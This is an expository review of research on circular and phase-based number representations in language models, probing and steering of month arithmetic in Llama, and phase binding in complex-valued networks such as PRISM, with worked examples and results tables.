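Engels and colleagues (2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year on circles. Zhou and colleagues (2024) found periodic features in the way pretrained models represent and add numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) described models representing numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight axis for size.

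### Telling 3 from 7

With T = 10, the numbers 3 and 7 have the same cosine:

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 108° | −0.309 | 0.951 | 1 |
| 7 | 252° | −0.309 | −0.951 | 1 |

A probe that reads only the cosine direction confuses 1 with 9, 2 with 8, 3 with 7 and 4 with 6. The sine separates each pair, but only by its sign. The two linear directions together recover the phase. The distance from the centre, which is the amplitude of the period-10 component, is the same for all ten digits, so it cannot distinguish them.

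A single direction 9 degrees away from the cosine axis gives all ten digits different values, but it puts them in the order 0, 1, 9, 2, 8, 3, 7, 4, 6, 5. The closest values are only 0.10 apart, compared with 0.62 for neighbouring digits on the circle, so a little noise would make some digits hard to distinguish along this direction.

A model can combine several periods to represent larger numbers. On a circle with period T = 100, the numbers 37 and 38 are 3.6 degrees apart, but on a circle with T = 2 they are on opposite sides. With T = 2, the sine is always 0 and the cosine is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, so the phase reduces to the sign of the cosine.

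### Fourier peaks and readable remainders

Researchers often look for circles like these with a Fourier transform. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether strong Fourier peaks guarantee that a probe can read off remainders. They arranged a model's embeddings (the vectors with which it starts processing each token) for the numbers 0 to 999 in order. They applied the transform to each coordinate along this sequence.

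The power at a given period is the squared amplitude of the wave with that period, summed over all coordinates. It describes the whole set of numbers, whereas the distance from the centre in the table describes one number. The power leaves out the phase of each wave and the direction in the embedding space along which the periodic signal lies.

Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, other designs such as Mamba, and older word vectors such as GloVe. Even a list of how often each number occurs in the training text had the same peaks, presumably because round numbers are common.

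To see what a peak implies, one can group the 1,000 numbers by their remainder and average the embeddings in each group. The researchers proved that

power at period T and its harmonics = 1,000 × average squared distance of the group averages from the overall average

Harmonics are waves that repeat a whole number of times within the period. If this power is zero, the groups have the same average, and logistic regression, the linear probe used here, can do no better than guessing. The paper states this for every linear probe, which is too strong. For example, if the even numbers lie at −1, −1 and 2 and the odd numbers at 1, 1 and −2, the averages are equal, but a threshold at 0 classifies four of the six correctly.

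High power shows only that the group averages differ, and individual numbers may be scattered far from their averages. The paper illustrates this with a one-dimensional embedding:

position of n = 5 × (last digit) + B × (n without its last digit)

With B = 0.03, the numbers 3, 13 and 993 lie at 15, 15.03 and 17.97, and the numbers ending in 4 start at 20. The last digits form ten separate bands, so a linear probe can identify all of them. With B = 31, the number 3 is at 15, 10 is at 31, 7 is at 35 and 13 is at 46. The bands overlap, and the best linear probe has an accuracy of only about 10.9%, compared with 10% for guessing. Changing B moves all ten group averages by the same amount, so the power at period 10 stays the same. A Fourier peak combines evidence from 1,000 numbers, while a probe classifies each number separately.

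### Trained models with similar peaks

Fu and colleagues then trained models of different designs on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. The table shows how well linear probes predicted remainders from the embeddings, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect classification.

| Source of the number vectors | Odd or even | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
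| Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent network | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | about 0 | about 0 |
| LSTM with residual connections | 85 | 39 |
| Frequency of each number in the text | about 0 | about 0 |

The LSTM is the clearest counterexample. It had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its best ratio of variation between groups to variation within groups was about a hundred times smaller. The large variation within each group obscured the periodic signal in the embeddings. Adding residual connections, which give a transformer its residual stream, made the remainders partly readable.

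The researchers also tested the effect of the training text by replacing every number in it with a random one, preserving only each number's overall frequency. A transformer trained on this text had nearly the same peaks as before, but its kappa for the last digit fell from 85 to about 0. It also learned addition much more slowly when the researchers later trained it on sums. Number frequencies are therefore enough to produce the peaks, but whether remainders can be read out depends on the contexts in which numbers appear.

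These results show that Fourier peaks alone are weak evidence, but remainders can still be read from large language models' hidden states. In eight pretrained models from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, the kappa for the last digit (the remainder mod 10) was at least 99.

### Models trained only on addition

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on addition and examined them with a circular probe. The probe maps each embedding linearly to a plane and picks the closest of ten directions, one for each last digit. It ignores distance from the centre, so it reads only phase. It identified the last digit with 84% accuracy in a model trained on numbers of up to nine digits, but with only 11% accuracy in a model trained on numbers of up to three digits.

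The difference probably comes from how the models split numbers into tokens. Each token holds up to three digits, so a nine-digit sum needs three tokens, and each one wraps around at 1,000. For instance, 700 + 800 gives 500 and a carry of 1. The three-digit problems included only sums up to 999, which never wrap around, so representing numbers on a circle had no advantage in that task.

The comparison between 84% and 11% doesn't test whether peaks guarantee readable remainders, because the three-digit model also lacked the usual peaks. The LSTM is a better test. The addition models do show that the periods come from the number base, since a model trained on sums in base 15 had readable remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10.

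### A probe made of sine waves

Published before these results, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* by Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) describes a probe that can identify numbers outside its training set. It first maps a hidden state to about 100 values z, one for each sine wave. It then gives every candidate number n a score:

score of n = sum over all waves of z × a × sin(fn + φ)

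Training sets each wave's amplitude a, frequency f and phase shift φ, and the probe predicts the number with the highest score. Because the waves cover all 1,000 candidates, the probe can also score numbers that were not in its training data.

The researchers tested the probe on six models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families, using numbers in ordinary sentences. Its accuracy on unseen numbers was above 90% in most layers, but lower in some first and last layers. Probes trained on arithmetic prompts did much worse on ordinary sentences, while those trained on ordinary sentences worked on both.

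Štefánik and colleagues argue that different models represent numbers in almost the same way. Part of their evidence is that eight models shared the same 63 strongest Fourier frequencies. This comparison uses only amplitudes, and much of the agreement could come from similarities in how often each number appears in the models' training text. Accuracy on unseen numbers is better evidence that the models encode usable values.

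The same probe works on days and months. The researchers trained it on all but one item of each list and tested it on the item left out. It got 6 of 7 days and 11 of 12 months right in every model, compared with 3 to 7 days and 5 to 10 months for an earlier probe. These are the best validation scores, so they are somewhat optimistic. Every error was on the first item, Monday or January. When the researchers reversed the lists, the errors moved to Sunday and December, which points to a flaw in the probe at position zero rather than anything unusual about Monday or January.

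They also used the probe to correct wrong answers in multiplication and division. When a model was about to make an error, they moved its hidden state towards a vector that the probe decodes as the right answer. This corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and up to 42% of division errors when they used the best strength for each layer. The method requires knowing the answer in advance, and it moves the whole state, so it doesn't isolate the effect of phase.

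### Month arithmetic in Llama

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. Although models arrange months on a circle, Llama does not get the answer by moving six steps around it.

The model's errors suggest that it does not add months by moving around a twelve-step circle, where passing December would be no harder than any other step. It was always right when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% of the time when the sum was larger and the answer had to wrap around.

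To test the idea directly, the researchers found small subspaces of the hidden state that contain the result and copied their contents between prompts. When they copied from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made it answer 14 or sometimes 114. More than 60% of these transfers from month questions to addition prompts gave the expected sum or that sum plus 100. The model often computed the right sum even when it named the wrong month. For example, it could reach 30 for "twenty months after October" and then fail to convert it to June.

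The month circle appears too late at the final token, where the model computes the answer, to be used for the addition. The sum was already present there after layer 18, but the researchers could find the circle reliably only in layers 22 to 25. They could find it at the word "August" throughout the network.

### Steering the phase

Feucht and colleagues looked in layer 18 for circles that represent the sum. They trained two linear probes for each period, one for the sine and one for the cosine, using only addition prompts such as "8+5=". The probes worked well for periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When applied to questions about months, the probes produced circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. On the period-10 circle, 2 is at 72 degrees and 14 is at 144 degrees, although both stand for February.

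The researchers then used the probes to change the sum. For each period, they measured the state's distance r from the centre of the circle and set the two coordinates to

10r cos θ and 10r sin θ

where θ is the phase of the desired sum. In "What is four months after March?", the sum is 7. Changing its phases to those of 6 should make the model answer "June" instead of "July". Averaged over all prompts, the intended month usually became the most likely answer. The same method worked for hours, weekdays and ordinary addition, although the probes had seen only addition.

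Steering was less reliable on individual prompts. It largely failed on "three months after January" but worked for most target months on "seven months after January". It also needed the factor of 10, so the edit changed amplitude as well as phase. But for any one prompt, the amplitude was the same for every target month, so the phase must have determined which month was chosen. The edit seems to have needed the large amplitude to outweigh other information in the network. Feucht and colleagues conclude that these features alone may not fully control the later computation.

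It is also unclear which number the model assigns to each weekday. The researchers got the most consistent results by treating Monday as 5 when copying sums and Saturday as 0 when steering. They say they don't understand this numbering, which makes the weekday results less convincing than those for months.

### The neurons that add

The addition depends heavily on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer 18 MLP. Each neuron multiplies two values that it computes from the hidden state. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 took one value mainly from the starting time and the other mainly from the number of hours to add. Such neurons could supply the products that adding angles requires.

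Feucht and colleagues set the outputs of these neurons to zero or reversed their signs:

| Task | Unedited | Set to zero | Sign reversed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months, adding 1 to 12 | 81% | 37% | 15% | 8% |
| Weekdays, adding 1 to 7 | 92% | 41% | 20% | 14% |
| Hours, adding 1 to 24 | 93% | 51% | 16% | 4% |
| Addition of numbers up to 100 | 95% | 24% | 3% | 0.5% |

Reversing the signs preserves the size of the neurons' contribution but rotates it by 180 degrees on every circle. Half a turn is 5 steps on the period-10 circle, 1 step on the period-2 circle and 2.5 steps on the period-5 circle. No whole-number shift matches all three, so the circles no longer correspond to a single sum. As in the sign test by Kong and colleagues, some of the extra damage may come from the larger displacement.

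All of these results come from one model. Another model might add months differently.

### Training a model on the circles

If imprecise circles cause some of Llama's errors, making the circles more precise might correct those errors. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this on the same model in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They added a small set of trainable weights at an early layer and left the original weights unchanged. Training moved the hidden states at layer 18 towards ideal points on eight circles. Four represented the starting month and four the number of months to add, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20.

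Training used the correct values of these two inputs but never the sum or the answer. For comparison, the researchers trained another version on the answers in the usual way. They trained both versions only on problems with sums up to 24, then tested them on sums up to 96.

A second task was to predict where lines break in text with a fixed line width. Llama stores the number of characters in the current line on a helix, in which two coordinates rotate and a third grows with the count, so this code uses both phase and magnitude. The error in the table is the average distance, in characters, between the predicted break and the correct one.

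| Version of the model | Months: accuracy | Line breaks: error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.3% | 13.5 |
| Trained on answers | 71.9% | 4.6 |
| Trained on the circles or helix | 73.3% | 7.3 |
| Original, with improved circles or helix copied in | 37.3% | 12.9 |

On the months task, training on the geometry worked as well as training on the answers. The 1.4-point difference means little because the researchers tried many settings and report the best ones. On the line-break task, training on the geometry did clearly worse overall, but nearly as well when the text already contained at least five lines of the same width.

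As the last row of the table shows, copying only the improved circles into the original model hardly helped, so better circles at that point can't explain the gain by themselves. Todd and colleagues recovered most of the gain by copying the 16 directions in which the original and trained models differed most. They conclude that the training also has useful effects outside the features it targets.

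Timing may explain part of the failure with months. The copied circles contain the two inputs, which the model adds at layer 18. Feucht and colleagues found that editing the starting month had much less effect after that layer's MLP. Improving the inputs at layer 18 could therefore come too late, while training at an earlier layer can change all the computation after it.

### Offsets between items

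Phase is relational in the sense that the difference between two phases gives the offset between two items. On a twelve-month circle, a difference of 120 degrees always means four months later, whichever month comes first. For two points (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) on a unit circle, the difference satisfies

cos(difference) = x₁x₂ + y₁y₂

sin(difference) = x₁y₂ − y₁x₂

Swapping two items on a circle leaves the cosine of the angle between them unchanged but reverses the sign of the sine. The distance between the items depends only on the cosine, so it doesn't capture their order. On a circle of radius 1, May and September are both 1.73 units from January, although May is four months after it and September is four months before it.

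The polar probe of Diego-Simón and colleagues detects relations that are each a fixed step in space. On a circle, "four months later" is instead a fixed rotation, so the step depends on the starting month. The step from January to May is (−1.5, 0.87), while the step from July to November is (1.5, −0.87), which points in the opposite direction. The steps average to zero over all twelve starting months, so a polar probe would find no prototype for this relation if the model stored the months only on a circle.

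The offset between two items depends on their values, regardless of how the text relates them. In "The meeting moved from March to May", the phases of the months show that they are two months apart, but not which one is the new date. A model would have to store that information in some other way.

The experiments also test only one use of phase. In the month questions, the model adds an offset given in the prompt to a starting month. Feucht and colleagues did not test questions about how far apart two given months are, which a model could answer by subtracting one phase from the other.

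## Networks built to carry relations in phase

On a month circle, the phase difference between two items depends only on which months they are. Some researchers have built networks that use phase differently, giving features that belong to the same thing the same phase.

Researchers who built networks to carry relations in phase wanted to solve the binding problem. An image of a red square and a blue circle has the same four features as an image of a blue square and a red circle: red, blue, square and circle. To distinguish the two images, a network has to store which colour goes with which shape, not just a list of features. Belonging to the same object is a relation between features, much as being the subject of a verb is a relation between words.

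### Information beyond the features

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure how much a hidden state contains about objects once the features are known. They describe each image with two lists. F states which features are present, and O states which combinations of features are present, such as "red square". If Z is the hidden state, the binding information is

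I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

Here I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The bar means "given". The equation holds because the list of objects determines the list of features.

Suppose someone knows that an image contains two objects and the features red, blue, square and circle. Two pairings of color and shape are possible, and if they are equally likely, the remaining uncertainty is 1 bit. A hidden state that contains only the features has 0 bits of binding information, and one that also contains the pairing has 1 bit.

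The researchers tested DINOv2-Large, a pretrained image transformer, on pictures of coloured shapes. Each picture had 18 objects in six colours and six shapes. On average, knowing the features left 32.9 bits of uncertainty about the objects. The table shows how much of this uncertainty different probes could resolve using either the summary token (a single vector for the whole image) or the hidden states of all the patches.

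| Hidden states | Probe | Binding information recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 0.8% |
| Summary token | Quadratic | 37.9% |
| Summary token | Neural network with four layers | 42.4% |
| All patches | Attention, then quadratic | 94.1% |

A quadratic probe multiplies pairs of coordinates and adds up the products. The linear probe's score looks worse than it should because the researchers subtracted the feature information that a quadratic probe had found. If they had subtracted what a linear probe found, the score would be about 9%, still far below the others.

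Much of the quadratic information has a simple form. One probe maps the state to a vector for the colour and another for the shape, then takes their dot product. It uses the same colour map for every red object and the same shape map for every square. It recovered only 2.4 bits less than the full quadratic probe, with a sixth as many parameters.

The patches probably do so much better because most show part of only one object. When an image contained a red square, the attention probe that tested for one almost always gave the most weight to a patch on it. Color and shape are thus bound largely by location. Huang and colleagues caution that the network may not use what their probes can decode. They also did not compare magnitudes with signs or phases.

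### Two objects at opposite phases

The idea of binding by phase comes from neuroscience. According to one theory, a neuron's firing rate signals that a feature is present, and the timing of its spikes signals which other features it belongs with. Neurons that respond to the same object would fire in synchrony. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain works this way.

Reichert and Serre (2014), in *Neuronal Synchrony in Complex-Valued Deep Networks*, expressed the theory in complex numbers, using magnitude for firing rate and phase for timing. Suppose a network has one unit for each of the four features above, all with magnitude 1. The units for one object's features have phase 0, and the units for the other's have phase π, or 180 degrees.

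| Unit | Red square, blue circle | Blue square, red circle |
|---|---|---|
| Red | phase 0 (+1) | phase 0 (+1) |
| Square | phase 0 (+1) | phase π (−1) |
| Blue | phase π (−1) | phase π (−1) |
| Circle | phase π (−1) | phase 0 (+1) |

The four magnitudes are 1, 1, 1, 1 in both images, so a magnitude readout can't tell the images apart. A phase readout compares the red unit with the square unit. The cosine of their phase difference is 1 in the first image, where the square is red, and −1 in the second.

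An ordinary linear probe may fail here too. Either object can have phase 0, so the network could also represent the first image with every sign reversed, as −1, −1, +1, +1. The scores w·h + b for a state and its reverse average to b, whichever image the state represents. To tell the images apart, a linear probe would need both scores to be positive for one image and negative for the other, so b would have to be both positive and negative. The product of the red and square coordinates does distinguish the images, because it is +1 for both versions of the first and −1 for both versions of the second.

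A network that grouped features by phase could therefore score poorly with a linear probe and much better with a quadratic one. DINOv2's summary token shows this pattern, though other codes could also produce it.

Magnitudes can still reveal the grouping if the network adds the units first:

|z₁ + z₂|² = |z₁|² + |z₂|² + 2|z₁||z₂| cos(phase difference)

The sum of the red and square units has magnitude 2 in the first image and 0 in the second. As with distances to fixed reference points, whether a magnitude loses the relation depends on which quantity is being measured.

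The scheme also has trouble with shared features. In an image of a red square and a red circle, a single red unit would need both phases at once. Image networks can avoid this by having a separate red unit for each location.

### From converted networks to rotating features

Adding complex numbers can cancel strong inputs completely, which is unrealistic for neurons. Reichert and Serre therefore calculated a unit's output from the average of two terms, the magnitude of the summed inputs and the sum of their magnitudes. If one input is 3 at phase 0 and another is 2 at phase π, the terms are 1 and 5, and their average is 3, the same as without the second input. If both inputs had the same phase, the average would be 5. A unit thus responds mainly to the features of one object and ignores weaker inputs of the opposite phase.

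Reichert and Serre first trained networks with real numbers and then converted them to use complex numbers. One experiment used images of eight corners, four arranged in a square and four placed at random. The corners of the square often settled on the same phase. Each unit in the first hidden layer took input from an area that covered only single corners, so the grouping must have come from higher layers. Reichert and Serre showed examples but did not measure overall performance, and they found that the conversion did not work consistently.

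In *Complex-Valued Autoencoders for Object Discovery*, Löwe, Lippe and colleagues (2022) trained a network whose states are complex from the start. The network receives an image in which every pixel has phase 0, compresses it and reconstructs it. Training compares only the magnitudes of the output with the original image, so it uses no labels for which pixels belong together. The network can still learn useful phases, because phases affect the magnitudes of sums inside it.

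To test the result, the researchers clustered the output pixels by phase and compared the clusters with the true objects. Their measure, the adjusted Rand index, is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. The network scored 1.000 on images of two or three simple shapes. Without the second term above, which weakens inputs that are out of phase, it scored 0.074 on images with two shapes.

The network still scored 0.948 on images with two identical triangles, so these phases do more than label kinds of shape. Only the differences between phases show which pixels belong together, because adding an angle to every input phase adds the same angle to every output phase.

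However, the output magnitudes contain a good copy of the image, and a person or a segmentation model could find the shapes in it. Discarding the phases therefore removes an explicit grouping but not all information about the objects. In the four-unit example, by contrast, the magnitudes are identical for both pairings, so the pairing can't be recovered from them.

With four shapes in each image, the score fell to 0.669. The main obstacle seems to be the number of shapes in an image, not the number of kinds, because the network scored 0.969 on images with two shapes chosen from five kinds. Four equally spaced phases are 90 degrees apart, while ten would be 36 degrees apart.

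*Rotating Features for Object Discovery* (Löwe, Lippe and colleagues, 2023) describes the next version, which replaces each complex number with a vector of several dimensions. The vector's length shows that a feature is present, and its orientation shows which object the feature belongs to. Ten dimensions allow ten orientations at right angles to one another. Vectors with six or more dimensions separated the four shapes perfectly, and the method scored 0.959 on images with ten shapes.

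On colour images, though, the network tended to group different shapes of the same colour, the kind of binding error it should prevent. Adding each object's depth to the input solved this. For photographs, the researchers gave the network features from DINO, a predecessor of DINOv2, instead of raw pixels. On the Pascal VOC collection, its object masks overlapped with the true objects by 0.407 on average, compared with 0.363 for clustering the DINO features directly. A method that assigns objects to separate slots and uses a transformer decoder reached 0.440.

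Most of the separation between objects was in the output. Löwe and colleagues could extract at most two objects at a time from the compressed middle layer, so later computation on that layer could not easily use the grouping.

### A language model with complex states

In *Language as a Wave Phenomenon*, Yıldırım and Yücedağ (2026) applied phase to text with PRISM, a model that represents each token as a vector of complex numbers. PRISM is the language counterpart of PRISM2D, the image classifier in which Yıldırım transplanted phases from one image to another.

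PRISM first rotates each coordinate by an angle proportional to the token's position in the text. Then, in place of attention, it applies a Fourier transform to each coordinate along the sequence, multiplies every wave by a learned complex number and transforms the result back. These learned numbers form a filter whose magnitudes strengthen or weaken the waves and whose phases shift them along the text. The phases therefore largely determine where in the sequence each token's information goes.

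The first experiment looked for word meaning in the phases of a small German-to-English translation model. Phase coherence measures how consistently two word vectors a and b differ in phase across their coordinates:

R = |sum of |a_k||b_k| e^(iΔ_k)| / sum of |a_k||b_k|

Here Δ_k is the phase difference at coordinate k. R is 1 if the difference is the same at every coordinate and close to 0 if the differences are random.

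| Word pairs | Example | Coherence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | schnell, rasch (both "fast") | 0.197 | 0.172–0.227 |
| Antonyms | Sommer, Winter | 0.133 | 0.114–0.155 |
| Random pairs | Haus, Tisch (house, table) | 0.071 | 0.059–0.082 |

In the 107 pairs, related words have more coherent phases, but the coherence doesn't identify which relation links them. Antonyms don't have opposite phases. The measure's outer absolute value would hide a difference of 180 degrees, but antonyms still scored 0.125 when Yıldırım and Yücedağ recalculated the measure without it. They attribute this to words such as "hot" and "cold" occurring in similar contexts, and they found a similar pattern in BERT.

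The measure can't capture order either, because swapping the words reverses every phase difference and leaves R unchanged. It also gives more weight to coordinates with large magnitudes, so it doesn't measure phase alone.

Among ambiguous words such as "bank", the fourth of the six encoder layers also turned a few much farther than the rest, which the researchers interpret as the model using phase to settle on a meaning. But they measured the angle between each word's whole state before and after the layer. This angle also changes when a layer strengthens some coordinates and weakens others without altering any phase.

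### Removing phase from PRISM

For a more direct test, the researchers trained models with about 33 million parameters each to fill in masked words in Wikipedia text. Each model read up to 4,096 tokens at once. PRISM in these tests also had one ordinary attention layer at the end. After training, the researchers edited its filter and reported how many times worse the model became. The constrained model uses activation functions and normalization that preserve phase, and the unconstrained model replaces them with ordinary ones that don't.

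| Change to the filter | Constrained model | Unconstrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the phases | 1.41 times | 1.51 times |
| Keep only the magnitudes | 153 times | 173 times |
| Reverse the phases | 245 times | 139 times |
| Shuffle the phases | 160 times | 161 times |
| Remove the filter | 328 times | 78 times |

Yıldırım and Yücedağ describe the first row as retaining more than 95% of performance, but do not define what the factors multiply. If they multiply perplexity, the constrained model's perplexity would rise from 6.06 to about 8.5, a noticeable loss, though the contrast with the other rows would still be enormous.

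These edits change the filter, which is part of the network's weights. The researchers also scrambled the hidden states, one layer at a time. In the unconstrained model, scrambling the phases made performance 72 to 205 times worse, depending on the layer, while scrambling the magnitudes made it only 1.1 times worse. In the constrained model, scrambling the phases made performance about 2,000 times worse.

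### How much of this is built in

The constrained model's dependence on phase is unsurprising because its design limits the use of magnitude. The unconstrained model is a better test. It still depended heavily on phase, and its perplexity was lower (5.80 against 6.06). The researchers conclude that the phase code emerges in training.

The unconstrained model still has the Fourier filter, though, which alone makes phase essential. With all its phases set to zero, the filter spreads each token's information equally to the left and right, and most strongly at the token's own position. Everything similarly collapses into a bright spot in Oppenheim and Lim's zero-phase pictures. Such a filter can't send information mainly to the following word, whatever the network has learned. Reversing the phases mirrors the filter, so information that should come from the left comes from the right. Large damage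 from either edit shows that the network uses word order, as any good language model must.

PRISM also stores each token's position as a rotation, so scrambling the phases of a hidden state destroys position along with anything else the phases encode. The experiment therefore can't show whether the phases encode which words belong together or only where the words are.

Scrambling the phases also moves the state further than scrambling the magnitudes. If the coordinates follow a complex Gaussian distribution, replacing all the magnitudes with random ones from the same distribution turns the state by only about 38 degrees, while random phases turn it by about 90. This follows from the same geometry as the sign transplants. The difference in angle probably doesn't explain a gap as large as 1.1 versus 72, but a fair comparison would move the states by equal distances. Scrambling signs in a real-valued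 network would also show whether this sensitivity is specific to complex-valued ones.

Yıldırım and Yücedağ describe the information in phase as relational. They test translation and the prediction of missing words, but neither test checks whether the model uses phase to distinguish "the cat chases the mouse" from "the mouse chases the cat".

There is some evidence that the complex states are useful. The researchers combined PRISM with a small transformer running in parallel, and this hybrid reached a perplexity of 4.94, versus 5.28 for an ordinary transformer of similar total size. Replacing the complex part with a real-valued one raised perplexity to 5.55. On translation, however, PRISM did slightly worse than both the transformer and FNet, an earlier model that mixes tokens with a Fourier transform and has no learned filter.

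The hybrid's advantage might also depend on the training settings. Kumar (2026), in *When do complex-valued neural networks help?*, compared complex and real networks at classifying radio signals. When all the networks used the complex network's best settings, it led the best real network by 22.9 percentage points. When each network used its own best settings, the lead shrank to 2.5 points. The shared learning rate was so high that some of the real networks stopped learning almost immediately.

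PRISM's comparisons on Wikipedia text also used the same peak learning rate, 0.001, for all models. In the translation experiments, the ordinary transformer was unstable even at 0.0008. The tasks and models differ, so this doesn't prove the transformer was at a disadvantage, but tuning each model separately could change the gap.

Ordinary networks don't need complex numbers to use phase. Multiplying by a complex number a + ib is the same as applying a particular linear map to two real coordinates:

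(x, y) → (ax − by, bx + ay)

Kumar shows that these are the only linear maps of two coordinates that give the same result whether one rotates the input or the output. A complex layer is therefore a restricted real layer, and the restriction can help when the task has the matching symmetry. Real-valued language models can store phases in pairs of coordinates and, as the polar probe suggests, encode relations by direction.

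### Tasks that need phase, amplitude or both

In May 2026, Kumar also tested which parts of a complex-valued signal different tasks need. One set of experiments used artificial signals modelled on EEG recordings of brain activity, with four channels and 64 time steps. At each step, one complex number per channel gave the strength and phase of its oscillation. Every task had four possible answers, so guessing would score 0.25.

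| Input to the network | Phase locking | Amplitude burst | Phase-amplitude coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude only | 0.250 | 0.946 | 0.263 |
| Phase only | 1.000 | 0.256 | 0.240 |
| Magnitude and phase | 0.971 | 0.933 | 0.881 |
| Real and imaginary parts | 0.981 | 0.311 | 0.343 |
| Complex network | 0.926 | 0.494 | 0.308 |

In the phase-locking task, the network must determine how far one channel lags behind another. The order of the channels matters because swapping them reverses the lag. The magnitude-only network did no better than guessing on this task. In the amplitude task, the network must identify which channel contains a burst of strong activity. Magnitude was enough for this, and phase alone was useless.

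Phase-amplitude coupling is also a relation, between the phase of an oscillation and the strength of activity. Neither phase nor strength was enough by itself, so a readout that keeps only phase or only magnitude can lose relational information.

The inputs in the last three rows of the table contain the same information, because the real and imaginary parts determine the magnitude and phase, and vice versa. But scores on the coupling task ranged from 0.308 to 0.881 across these rows. A low score here therefore means the information was hard to use in that form after only 120 training steps, not that it was missing.

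The experiments were a pilot with three random seeds, using signals constructed so that different tasks depended on different parts. The experiments don't show how often real brain recordings or hidden states fall into each case. Similarly, in Kumar's tests with simulated quantum states, networks could identify a particle's momentum perfectly from the phases, while magnitudes alone gave 0.250, again the level of guessing. Momentum determines how quickly the phase changes from one point to the next, so identifying it also depends on phase differences.

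Phase differences were also more robust than absolute phases. Kumar trained networks on radio signals that carry data in their phase, then rotated all the phases of the test signals by the same angle. The complex network's accuracy fell from 0.821 to 0.252, below the 0.333 that the magnitude-only network scored without the rotation. A similar shift of the reference phase hardly affected the phase-only network in the EEG task, which still scored 0.994, because the lag between two channels stays the same when both phases shift together.
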